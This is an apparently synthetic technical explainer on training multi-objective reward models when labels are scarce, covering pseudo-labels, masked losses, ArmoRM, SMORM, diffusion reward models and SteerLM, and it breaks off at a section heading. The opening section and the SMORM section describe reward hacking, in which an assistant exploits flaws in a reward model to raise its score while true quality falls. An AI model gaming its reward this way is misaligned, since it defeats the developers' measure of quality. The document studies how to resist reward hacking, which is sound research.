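# Training reward models on scarce objectives with labels from other models

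## Reward models, missing labels and the ways to fill them

A reward model scores another model's outputs or picks the better of two. Developers use these scores or choices to train the other model or to select among its outputs. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which one they chose. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can score millions of answers without a person reading them.

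Each quality that a reward model judges, such as helpfulness, safety or factual accuracy, is an objective and needs its own labelled examples. Any reader can say which of two answers was more helpful, but judging which was more accurate requires checking facts and, for medical or legal answers, expertise. Labels are therefore scarce for all but a few objectives. When human labels are missing, developers often use labels from another model, called pseudo-labels. The model that produces them is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student.

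### How a reward model learns to score

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. The people who supply the training data usually give choices instead of numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the two:

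$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers the first answer, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. The Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, where c marks the chosen answer and r the rejected one:

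$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a single score has no fixed meaning.

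Developers use the reward model's scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. In best-of-n selection, the assistant writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the assistant. Both procedures search for whatever the reward model scores highly, so a flaw that affects one answer in a thousand in the training data can appear in a large share of the selected answers. Reward hacking occurs when the assistant learns to exploit such flaws.

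Some datasets hold ratings instead of choices, for instance a mark for helpfulness and another for accuracy. Here developers can train a multi-objective reward model, which has one output per objective, with a plain regression loss. For an answer with ratings s₁ to s_K on K objectives:

$$\mathcal{L}_{reg} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(r_k(x,y)-s_k\big)^2$$

Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so the K scores must be combined. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the reward model ArmoRM predicts 19 scores and combines them with a gating network, a small network that sets the weight of each score based on the prompt.

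A scalar reward model outputs a single number directly (*RRC* (2026) uses the term discriminative). *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists among its weaknesses a mismatch between the text prediction that the language model learned and the scoring task that the added layer imposes on it. Generative reward models avoid this mismatch by writing a critique or checking the solution in text before giving a verdict. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, credit them with more robust and more general judgment, but Lambert notes that they tend to trail other reward models on the usual benchmarks. Whether they judge better therefore seems unsettled, and writing a critique takes more computing time per verdict.

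### A table with empty cells

The training data is like a table with a row for each response and a column for each objective. Suppose a developer has 100,000 responses, and people have scored all of them for helpfulness but only 4,000 for factual accuracy.

| Responses | Helpfulness | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,000 | human score | human score |
| 4,001 to 100,000 | human score | empty |

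A little under half of the cells are empty in a table with two columns, and most are empty in one with nineteen columns drawn from separate datasets. In *Multi-task learning on partially labeled datasets via invariant/equivariant semi-supervised learning*, a paper on image data, Martí i Rabadán, Pieropan and colleagues (2026) attribute such gaps to the price of each kind of label, the expertise it requires, changing project priorities, and different teams labeling different things.

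Much of the reason is cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that comparing two summaries costs about $0.67 with a human annotator and about $0.06 with a language model. At those prices, filling the 96,000 empty cells would cost about $64,000 by hand and under $6,000 by machine. These estimates leave out the cost of setting up the language model. They also leave out training annotators, and checking facts takes longer than reading two summaries, so the human labels would probably cost more than $64,000.

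The developer has four options.

The cells can stay blank if training uses a masked loss, which multiplies each term of the regression loss by 1 where a label exists and by 0 where it does not. The accuracy output learns from 4,000 responses, while the layers it shares with the helpfulness output learn from all 100,000. This method adds no false labels to the table. Martí i Rabadán and colleagues object that it under-uses the data, since most responses contribute nothing to the rarer objective.

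A single-task reward model that scores only accuracy can fill in the column's 96,000 missing labels. These pseudo-labels draw on new human judgments if the developer trained the model on a separate collection of fact-checked answers, but not if the developer trained it on the 4,000 labels already in the table.

A language model can do the same job from written instructions. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats this as replacing the probability that a person prefers the first answer with the probability that the language model does. The survey raises the questions of how closely this proxy matches human judgment and how its bias affects what comes after. Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), calls the practice a default method and gives the rule of thumb that the human data it replaces is noisy but has little bias.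 How the developer asks for the labels matters too. In *RM-Distiller* (2026), the language model improves an answer and then scores the improved version with the old version's score in view, because relative scores give steadier differences for the student to learn from.

The remaining option leaves the table as it is and distils the teacher's behaviour directly. It suits generative reward models, where the student writes a critique and the teacher supplies, for each word or part of a word, the probability that it would have written the same thing. Su and colleagues argue that this gives the student more information than a verdict alone, which provides the same signal for a careful critique and a lucky one. Their method needs the teacher's word-by-word probabilities and a vocabulary shared by both models, which rules out most teachers that a developer can reach only through a paid service.

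### Hard and soft labels

A teacher that fills a cell can do so in two forms. A hard label states only the verdict, such as "the first answer is more accurate". A soft label states the teacher's probability for it, such as 0.6. To train on soft labels, developers replace the Bradley-Terry loss with a version that weights both outcomes. With q for the teacher's probability and Δ for the student's score difference:

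$$\mathcal{L}_{soft} = -q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

*Who can we trust?* (2026) calls the two versions hard and soft Bradley-Terry; the soft version reduces to the hard one when q is 0 or 1. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − q. With a hard label, the slope never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart however close the comparison was. With a soft label of 0.6, the slope reaches zero when the scores differ by about 0.4, and training stops pushing them apart. Minimising this loss amounts to matching the labeller's distribution of verdicts, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains.

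The case for soft labels goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). A small network for recognising handwritten digits made 146 test errors when trained on hard labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the soft labels of a large network, which itself made 67. In another experiment, Hinton and his colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single parameter, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities had shown which other digits look a little like a 3. In speech recognition, a network trained on 3% of the data reached 57.0% accuracy with soft labels and 44.5% with hard ones.

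These gains may be smaller for reward models. The speech system chose among 14,000 classes, so a soft label held a lot of information about which classes were similar. A preference between two answers has only two outcomes, so a soft label adds just one number, which shows how close the choice was.

That number also has to be accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a scalar reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, converting its raw scores into probabilities that an answer was correct. The model predicted 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47. Some of this error was to be expected, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the zero point of the scale. The difference between two scores for the same prompt is easier to justify as a probability than a single score is. When a language model compares two answers, its probabilities can depend on which answer comes first in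 the prompt, so the probability that A beats B in one order and the probability that B beats A in the other don't add up to one.

### The recipe from computer vision

Computer vision researchers faced the problem of missing labels before reward model researchers did. Ghiasi, Zoph and colleagues (2021) had one dataset with a class name for each picture, another with boxes around objects and a third with an object class for every pixel, but no large dataset with all three kinds of label. *Multi-Task Self-Training for Learning General Representations* describes their general method: train a specialist teacher for each task, have all the teachers label one large dataset, and train a single student on all the tasks together.

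The team used four teacher models. They trained the classification teacher on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, the object detector on 600,000 pictures and the segmentation model, which assigns a class to each pixel, on 118,000. For depth, they downloaded a model already trained on 1.9 million. For detection, they kept only boxes with a score of at least 0.5. For segmentation, they applied the same threshold and marked pixels below it "ignore", which masks the loss for those pixels. For classification, they used soft labels, which had worked better than hard ones, and for depth they used the teacher's estimate unchanged. They used human labels where these existed, and weighted them the same as pseudo-labels in the loss. The student had one shared network with a small separate head for each task, much like a multi-objective reward model, and was no larger than its teachers.

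Ghiasi and colleagues measured what the student had learned by fine-tuning it on six further datasets with human labels. The figures below are percentages on each test's usual metric, and higher is better. The two middle columns compare training on ImageNet class labels with and without added pseudo-labels. The two right-hand columns compare training on three pooled labelled datasets with the missing labels left blank or filled in.

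| Test | ImageNet labels only | ImageNet plus pseudo-labels | Three datasets, gaps blank | Three datasets, gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (CIFAR-100) | 85.4 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 86.3 |
| Detection (Pascal) | 79.3 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Segmentation (Pascal) | 70.6 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 82.3 |
| Depth (NYU) | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Segmentation (ADE) | 39.8 | 43.5 | 43.9 | 45.4 |
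| Surface direction (DIODE) | 48.9 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 54.7 |

Pseudo-labels helped on every test, including surface direction, for which there was no teacher. But the gain over leaving the missing labels blank was only 0.2 to 1.5 points, far smaller than the gain over ImageNet labels alone, so most of the benefit came from training on several tasks. Adding a task did not improve every result. Depth labels on their own lowered classification by 1.0 point and ADE segmentation by 0.3, and the loss on classification disappeared only after the detection labels were added.

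The method scaled to 300 million images. A student trained on them with only pseudo-labels beat a model trained on the images' own class labels in five of the six tests. The teachers that produced the pseudo-labels were trained on only about 3.7 million labelled images.

Another result in the same paper matters more for reward models. The detection teacher scored 26.1 on its own task. Students that learned detection from its pseudo-labels on two unlabelled datasets scored 20.6 and 20.7, so the larger dataset made almost no difference. The students were not trained on any images from the teacher's dataset, so the drop reflects both imperfect labels and the change of images. Still, the favourable results in the table all come after a further round of training on human labels. Developers normally use a reward model's scores directly, so the fall from 26.1 is the closer guide for them.

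### How a student can gain anything

A student model that fits its teacher's labels perfectly reproduces the teacher, errors included. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* that once the student's probabilities equal the teacher's soft labels, the loss provides no further training signal. In their experiment, a teacher with 83.3% accuracy labelled 1.3 million pictures, and a student of the same design trained on them reached 83.2%. When the team made the student's task harder by distorting its pictures and randomly switching off parts of its network, it reached 83.9%. Any gain has to come from something that keeps the student from copying the teacher or from something the student sees that the teacher did not, and there are four candidates.

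One benefit of the teacher's labels is that they cover a wider range of inputs. In the running example, the accuracy output trains on 96,000 more responses, which may include topics and styles missing from the 4,000 labelled ones. How much it improves depends on how well the teacher judges those responses. When Xie and colleagues went from 1.3 million to 130 million unlabelled images, the student's lead over a model trained only on human labels grew from 0.6 to 1.1 points, though they also used stronger distortions in the larger run.

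Random errors can average out. If a teacher mislabels answers in no particular pattern, the student sees many correct labels on similar answers and cannot fit the wrong ones without memorising them. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proves this for cases where wrongly labelled inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours and the student mostly treats neighbours alike. There is also some empirical evidence. In *Multistage Collaborative Knowledge Distillation from a Large Language Model* (2023), a student trained on 4,000 pseudo-labelled sentences nearly matched its teacher on the half of the test where the teacher did best and beat it on the other half. The near match is the better evidence, because almost any different model would gain something on sentences picked for the teacher's failures. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration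 in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) also attributes its student's steadier probabilities to averaging over an erratic teacher. Averaging does not remove systematic errors, so if the teacher overrates long answers throughout the 96,000 labels, the student learns to overrate them too.

A more capable student can also do better with the same labels. Lang and colleagues describe a teacher that calls a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise abstains. A student that only counts words can copy the rule exactly and learn nothing else, while one that starts from a pretrained representation of meaning corrects some of the rule's mistakes and handles reviews with neither word. For a simple kind of regression, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) cites a bound under which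 the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the squared disagreement between them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, show that a student can reach the best possible rate of improvement even when more data no longer helps its teacher. Both results concern models far simpler than a language model, and the bound holds only under assumptions about what the student can represent, so disagreeing with the teacher does not by itself make a student more accurate.

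The last candidate is selection among the labels. Xie and colleagues dropped every picture for which the labelling model's confidence was 0.3 or lower and capped the number per class, which left 81 million distinct pictures out of about 300 million. Selection raises the share of correct labels if the labelling model is right more often when it is confident, but it doesn't correct any of them. It also reduces coverage, because a threshold removes the responses the model is unsure about, and for an objective like factual accuracy those are often the ones for which the developer most needed a label.

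## Leaving missing labels blank: ArmoRM, SMORM and diffusion reward models

Any method of filling the empty cells has to do better than the simpler option of leaving them empty. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) left them empty when training ArmoRM, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They wanted a score that a developer could break down to see, for example, whether an answer won on helpfulness or merely on length. They also disliked the common practice of turning ratings into pairs before training, because it treats a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 the same as a pair rated 2 and 3.

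### Nineteen objectives from eight datasets

The team merged eight public datasets of rated answers, each of which covers only a few objectives.

| Dataset | Examples | Objectives with labels |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | one general score |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following and readability of code |
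| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | safe or unsafe |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | score from a judging language model |
| Argilla-Math | 2,400 | instruction following (same objective as in UltraFeedback) |

With 585,400 examples and 19 objectives, the merged table has about 11.1 million cells. The datasets fill about 1.9 million of them, or 17%. The team rescaled all ratings to a 0–1 scale and counted "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. Some objectives look like duplicates, such as correctness in HelpSteer and truthfulness in UltraFeedback. The team kept them apart because the raters and their instructions differed. HelpSteer's answers were rated by 200 people and UltraFeedback's by GPT-4.

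Most of ArmoRM's labels still came from a model, since GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback make up 1.2 million of the 1.9 million. By leaving cells blank, the developers only avoided having a model also guess ratings for the 240,000 UltraFeedback answers on safety, code style and the other missing objectives.

For each answer, training uses the masked loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{mask} = \sum_{k=1}^{19} m_k\big(w_k^\top f(x,y)-s_k\big)^2$$

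Here f(x, y) is the language model's final internal state, a list of numbers used as the answer's features. The weights w_k form the output head for objective k, and the mask m_k is 0 for each missing rating.

### What a scarce objective gets from a masked loss

In the running example, a training batch of 100 responses contains 100 helpfulness errors to correct and, on average, 4 accuracy errors. Only the 4 accuracy errors change the accuracy head, but all 104 errors change the features if the developer trains the whole language model and not just the heads.

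Whether this helps accuracy depends on what people rewarded when they scored helpfulness. If they preferred answers with specific dates and figures, the model will learn features that detect these, and 4,000 labels may be enough for the accuracy head to learn to use them. If they preferred a confident tone, the features will detect tone, which is of little use for accuracy. Because 96% of the error terms come from helpfulness, the helpfulness scores largely determine which features form. The developer can multiply the accuracy terms by 25 to balance the two objectives, but the model then relies heavily on the same 4,000 labels and may memorise their mistakes.

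ArmoRM does not get this benefit. Wang, Xiong and colleagues started from FsfairX, a Llama-3 8B reward model already trained on preference pairs. They froze it and fitted only the 19 heads, using a standard linear regression routine on a CPU. With frozen features, the masked loss splits into 19 separate regressions, so deleting the 200,000 Prometheus examples would not change the safety head. Anything the objectives share comes from the earlier training on preference pairs.

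Freezing the language model also makes it risky to train on objectives with very few labels. Llama-3 8B turns each answer into 4,096 features, and a linear head has one weight for each. Plain regression on 4,000 accuracy labels could therefore fit every label exactly, including the mistakes, and would probably do badly on new answers. A penalty on large weights would reduce this overfitting. ArmoRM's rarest objective has 13,000 labels, about three times the number of weights.

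### From 19 scores to one

Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue that fixed weights are too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when someone wants help with algebra. ArmoRM's gating layer, a network with three hidden layers, takes the features of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights g_k that sum to 1. The final score is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,\big(r_k(x,y)-\lambda_k\, r_{verbosity}(x,y)\big)$$

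The subtraction corrects for length, because most of the 19 scores rise with the verbosity score. The team set each λ_k so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity on UltraFeedback, then trained only the gate, with the Bradley-Terry loss, on about a million preference pairs from ten datasets.

RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for FsfairX, 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Its largest gains over FsfairX were on difficult chat questions (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3). The comparison includes no model that learned from the gate's million pairs without the 19 scores, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the ratings. The gate's training data included 80,000 pairs on step-by-step mathematics, which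 may explain part of the gain on reasoning.

In ArmoRM's model card, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues work through one example, an answer listing synonyms for "beautiful". The five HelpSteer heads give scores of 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3, fairly close to the human ratings of 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2. Oddly for a list of synonyms, the largest weight is 0.20 for code complexity, followed in magnitude by −0.11 for verbosity and 0.08 for instruction following.

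The code complexity head learned only from a coding dataset, because the masked loss skips examples that have no label for a head. Its score for a list of synonyms is therefore an extrapolation. The gate learned to give this score a large weight because it helped predict preferences, regardless of what it measures on such a prompt. The weights would mislead a developer who took them as an explanation of the overall score.

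### Whether the heads measure what their names say

An informal audit of ArmoRM measured how often each of its 19 heads gave the higher score to the answer that people had preferred. To pass, a head had to reach 65% and meet two statistical checks. On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose either the more helpful or the less harmful answer, 1 head passed. On RewardBench, 17 passed. The auditor also built pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, in which one rating differed by at least 2 points and the other four by at most 1. On these pairs, the verbosity head was right 95% of the time and the complexity head 86%, though the complexity figure rests on only 35 pairs. The same heads had scored 39% and 38% on HH-RLHF.

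The auditor concluded that a head can look valid or useless depending on the test data. That seems right, but the failures on HH-RLHF are weaker evidence than they appear. People don't always prefer the longer answer, so a verbosity head that works perfectly can still score below 50%. A perfect helpfulness head can also score below 50% when people were choosing the less harmful answer, since that answer is often a refusal. The heads that succeeded on HelpSteer2 did so partly because they were trained on HelpSteer, an earlier dataset with the same five attributes.

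A more serious problem is that the audit has results for heads called engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, none of which is among the 19 that Wang, Xiong and colleagues list in the model card. The auditor may have attached the wrong names to many outputs, so the findings about the "safety" head are unreliable. The names of the five HelpSteer heads do match those in the model card.

Regardless of how the heads are named, 25 of the 171 possible pairs had scores that correlated above 0.7, although the weights of different heads pointed in nearly independent directions. The overlap must then come mostly from the features, in which many good qualities rise and fall together. This may be because FsfairX learned those features by predicting overall preference.

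### Weighting scores by their entropy

ArmoRM's gate needs a million pairs to learn which scores to rely on. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, propose a shortcut that needs no training. They asked Llama3-70B-Instruct to rate the answers in 70,000 preference pairs against ten safety rules, such as avoiding stereotypes, so their table has model-made labels in every cell. For each rule k they computed the entropy of the ratings, where p_k(z) is the share of answers with rating z, and turned it into a weight:

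$$H_k=-\sum_z p_k(z)\log p_k(z), \qquad w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if the ratings spread evenly over the scale. At the default setting τ = 2, a rule with entropy 1 gets 1.65 times the weight of a rule with entropy 2. The method penalises entropy because rules with more evenly spread ratings agreed less often with people's choices, with a correlation of −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset.

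On RewardBench's safety tests, the entropy weights scored 88.5, against 85.5 for equal weights and 86.0 for a trained gate like ArmoRM's. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tests, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%, a difference of about 17 of the test's 136 pairs. With FsfairX as the starting model, the entropy weights scored 83.1 and equal weights 77.7.

The correlations come from ten rules, and they don't follow from the definition of entropy. Ratings can spread out because the rater is guessing or because the answers really differ. A rule that gives every answer full marks has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, though it doesn't distinguish between answers. Li and colleagues prove that training would give a maximum-entropy rule almost no weight, but they define such a rule as one that doesn't rate better answers higher, which assumes that high entropy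 makes a rule uninformative. The method would also work badly on a merged table like ArmoRM's. A safe-or-unsafe label has only two values, so its entropy can't exceed 0.69, while a five-point rating can reach 1.61. The safety label would get extra weight just because its scale is coarser.

### Training on pairs and ratings together

ArmoRM uses preference pairs before and after it learns from ratings, but never at the same time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on both at once. Their model, SMORM, has one language model with two sets of outputs, a preference head w_S and a group of attribute heads W_M:

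$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{pairs}\Big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top (f(x,y_c)-f(x,y_r))\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{rated}\Big[\big\|W_M^\top f(x,y)-s\big\|^2\Big]$$

The pairs and the rated answers may come from different datasets. A pair without ratings contributes only to the first term, so this is again training with missing labels left blank. But here the language model is also trained, and both terms shape its features.

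Pairs can in this way improve attribute scores without new attribute labels. Suppose the developer in the running example also has 100,000 pairs in which people chose the better answer. Training on each pair pushes the features of the chosen and rejected answers apart. The accuracy head then fits its 4,000 labels to features that already separate good answers from bad ones. If accurate answers are usually among the good ones, the head will score new answers for accuracy more reliably.

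Zhang and colleagues state the link as a theorem. Once both sets of heads are fully trained, the average attribute score r_m and the preference score r_s of any answer satisfy

$$r_m(x,y)\;\ge\; c\,r_s(x,y)-\varepsilon$$

The constant c is the average gap in attribute score between chosen and rejected answers, divided by their gap in preference score. The theorem assumes that chosen answers tend to have better attributes, which makes c positive. A higher preference score then raises the lower limit on the average attribute score, but not necessarily the score itself. If ε is large, the limit is so low that it guarantees almost nothing. The limit also applies only to the average over all attributes, so accuracy could fall while helpfulness and coherence rise, and the inequality would still hold.

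A second result connects the two losses. The Bradley-Terry probability changes by at most a quarter of any change in the score difference, so the average error in predicted preference is at most ¼√(2·MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error of the scores. If scores are typically off by 0.4, the predicted probabilities are off by at most about 0.14 on average. The regression loss lowers squared error, so it also lowers this limit on preference errors. The team then argues that joint training gives both sets of heads a lower squared error than separate training, because both datasets carry information about the same features. This holds if there is enough data and one set of features suits every objective. The second condition would fail for accuracy when people prefer a fluent falsehood.

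To test the attribute heads, the team ranked answers by their average attribute score, with and without joint training. Like RewardBench, RM-Bench consists of pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, so random guessing scores about 50 on both.

| Starting model | Preference pairs | Attribute ratings | RewardBench, ratings only | RewardBench, joint | RM-Bench, ratings only | RM-Bench, joint |
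|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 | 50.2 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 51.8 | 54.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 | 57.2 | 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 52.0 | 64.4 |

Joint training helped in every row, and it also helped the preference head, which rose from 64.2 to 71.0 on RewardBench with Gemma 2B and 40,000 pairs. But the tests measure overall preference, which is what the added pairs train. They don't show whether the correctness score became a better measure of correctness, which a developer with 4,000 accuracy labels would need to know.

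The team also added a gate like ArmoRM's to SMORM and compared the result with larger models. A 7B version trained on 20,000 HelpSteer2 ratings and 40,000 preference pairs averaged 89.0 over RewardBench's four main categories, against 88.8 for a 70B reward model trained on the same ratings. The smaller model's lead comes from ordinary chat; the larger model did better on safety and reasoning. An 8B version of SMORM matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4 with 20,000 rated answers and 80,000 pairs, about a sixteenth of ArmoRM's data.

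### Reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts

Zhang and colleagues designed SMORM mainly to resist reward hacking out of distribution. They trained reward models on Skywork80K, a set of preference pairs, and added attribute ratings only for answers already in that set. They then optimised a Gemma 2B assistant on 20,000 prompts from another preference set, Unified-Feedback, trying both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection with n up to 405. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model, a 7B model fine-tuned on all of Unified-Feedback. Reward hacking appears when the trained reward model's score rises while the gold score falls.

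Several existing methods failed this test in one of the two procedures. ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length, raised the gold score slightly in best-of-n selection but lowered it in reinforcement learning. GRM, which adds a text-writing task to reward model training, raised the gold score in reinforcement learning but lowered it in best-of-n selection. Averaging the scores of a separately trained preference model and attribute model avoided the decline, but it did worse in best-of-n selection than the preference model alone because the attribute model was too weak. SMORM had the highest gold scores in both procedures. Its preference head did about as well alone as in combination with the attribute heads, so the ratings had already improved the features it uses.

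When the reward models were built on Mistral 7B, the older methods showed no clear reward hacking, though SMORM still did best. The gold model limits what these results can establish, because it is itself a reward model with flaws that an assistant might exploit, and people could have ranked the answers differently.

### A mask as part of the input

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, return to ArmoRM's data and its frozen FsfairX features but replace the linear heads with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. During training, they add random noise to an answer's ratings, and a small network learns to predict the noise ε from the noisy ratings, the answer's features and the mask m. The mask is thus an input as well as a part of the loss:

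$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\sum_k m_k}\sum_{k=1}^{19} m_k\big(\hat\epsilon_k-\epsilon_k\big)^2$$

The division gives an answer with one rating the same weight as an answer with five. All 19 objectives pass through the same three layers, so labels for one objective train layers that the others use. This doesn't happen in ArmoRM, which fits a separate regression for each objective. But hardly any answer has ratings from two of the merged datasets, so the network gets almost no evidence about how, for example, GPT-4's honesty rating relates to the BeaverTails safety label.

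To score an answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which yields 19 scores. It repeats this 32 times, and the final score is the plain average of all the results, without a gate. The team also trained a version on 273,000 preference pairs that had no ratings, using made-up targets of 0.5 for the chosen answer and −0.5 for the rejected one. The table compares averages over six scores from five recent benchmarks. Its last column gives an assistant's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, after reinforcement learning with each reward model. Before that training, the assistant scored 59.4.

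| Reward model | Benchmark average | Assistant's MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 64.3 | 73.6 |
| ArmoRM | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Diffusion, 19 ratings | 66.2 | 74.8 |
| Diffusion, pairs only | 65.8 | not reported |

ArmoRM performs worse than the model it was built from, both as a judge and as a source of reward. Its lead on the original RewardBench did not carry over. The diffusion model scored higher than ArmoRM with the same data and features, although more than half of the difference comes from one benchmark, RMB. Wang, He and colleagues credit the new head, but the two models also combine scores differently, so ArmoRM's gate and length correction might explain part of the gap. The version without ratings trails by only 0.4 points, so the 19 columns added little to the overall score. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8B reward model with different training data and a different starting model,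 scored 76.9 on the same benchmarks, a far larger difference than any between heads.

The 32 samples also show how much the scores for one answer vary. In a part of HelpSteer2 with several ratings per answer, 43% of answers had helpfulness ratings at least 2 points apart on a scale from 0 to 4. The diffusion model's scores split into separate clusters for 63% of the answers that had both low and high ratings, and for 38% of those on which raters nearly agreed. When the team used the spread to discard the 30% of comparisons with the most uncertain outcome, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% on RMB's helpfulness pairs, and by 2.8 points on average on a benchmark of factual and technical correctness.

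## Scoring every dataset with existing attribute models: SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context

A developer can fill in missing labels by training a scorer on the datasets that have them and running it on the ones that don't. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this at NVIDIA in *SteerLM*. They wanted to avoid reinforcement learning, which is complicated to set up, and to let users choose qualities such as humour when they ask a question. They therefore trained the assistant with each answer's scores in the prompt, so that users could later get the qualities they want by putting those scores in the prompt.

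### SteerLM's four steps

The first step trains the scorer, which the team calls an attribute prediction model. Its data came from Open Assistant (OASST), a set of 48,800 conversations with ratings by volunteers. The team kept 7 of the 13 ratings (quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness) and turned each into a whole number from 0 to 9. A language model then learned to read a prompt x and an answer y and write out the ratings v as text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9":

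$$\mathcal{L}_{1} = -\sum_t \log P(v_t \mid x, y, v_{<t})$$

Here v_t is the next piece of the ratings text and v_{<t} is everything before it, so the humour rating can depend on the quality rating the model has just written.

In the second step, the team used this model to rate all of HH-RLHF, whose 348,600 conversations have no attribute ratings, and all of OASST. The model always writes the most probable rating, so these are hard labels, which don't show whether a 6 was nearly certain or only slightly more probable than a 3.

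The third step trains the assistant. A fresh language model learns to write each answer from the prompt and the ratings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{3} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

Bad answers can stay in the training data because their low ratings mark them as bad. To get a good answer, SteerLM sets quality and helpfulness to 9 and every other attribute to 0.

In the fourth step, the assistant writes new answers with quality set to 9, the attribute model rates them, and the assistant trains on the answers with those ratings. For example, if the attribute model rates an answer's quality as 5, the assistant trains on it with quality set to 5 instead of 9.

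The team added these components one at a time to a 43-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared each version's answers to 80 questions with those of ChatGPT 3.5.

| Training data, each row adding to the one above | Score relative to ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|
| OASST without ratings | 79.7% |
| Human ratings in the prompt | 96.2% |
| Training on the 3,400 best-rated answers | 98.1% |
| Predicted ratings in place of human ones | 102.7% |
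| HH-RLHF with predicted ratings, and 910 examples about the assistant's identity | 103.7% |
| The assistant's own answers (step four) | 104.2% |

Most of the benefit of the pseudo-labels came from replacing existing human ratings with predicted ones, which gained 4.6 points. Adding predicted ratings to 348,600 unrated conversations gained only 1.0 point. Dong and colleagues think that volunteers applied different standards and that the attribute model evened these out, which would be a case of random errors averaging out.

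These results all come from 80 questions and one judge that tends to favour long answers. SteerLM's final answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT's. Twelve human judges also ranked SteerLM first, with an estimated win rate of 59% against ChatGPT 3.5, though the confidence intervals of the two models' ratings overlap.

### HelpSteer's nine attributes

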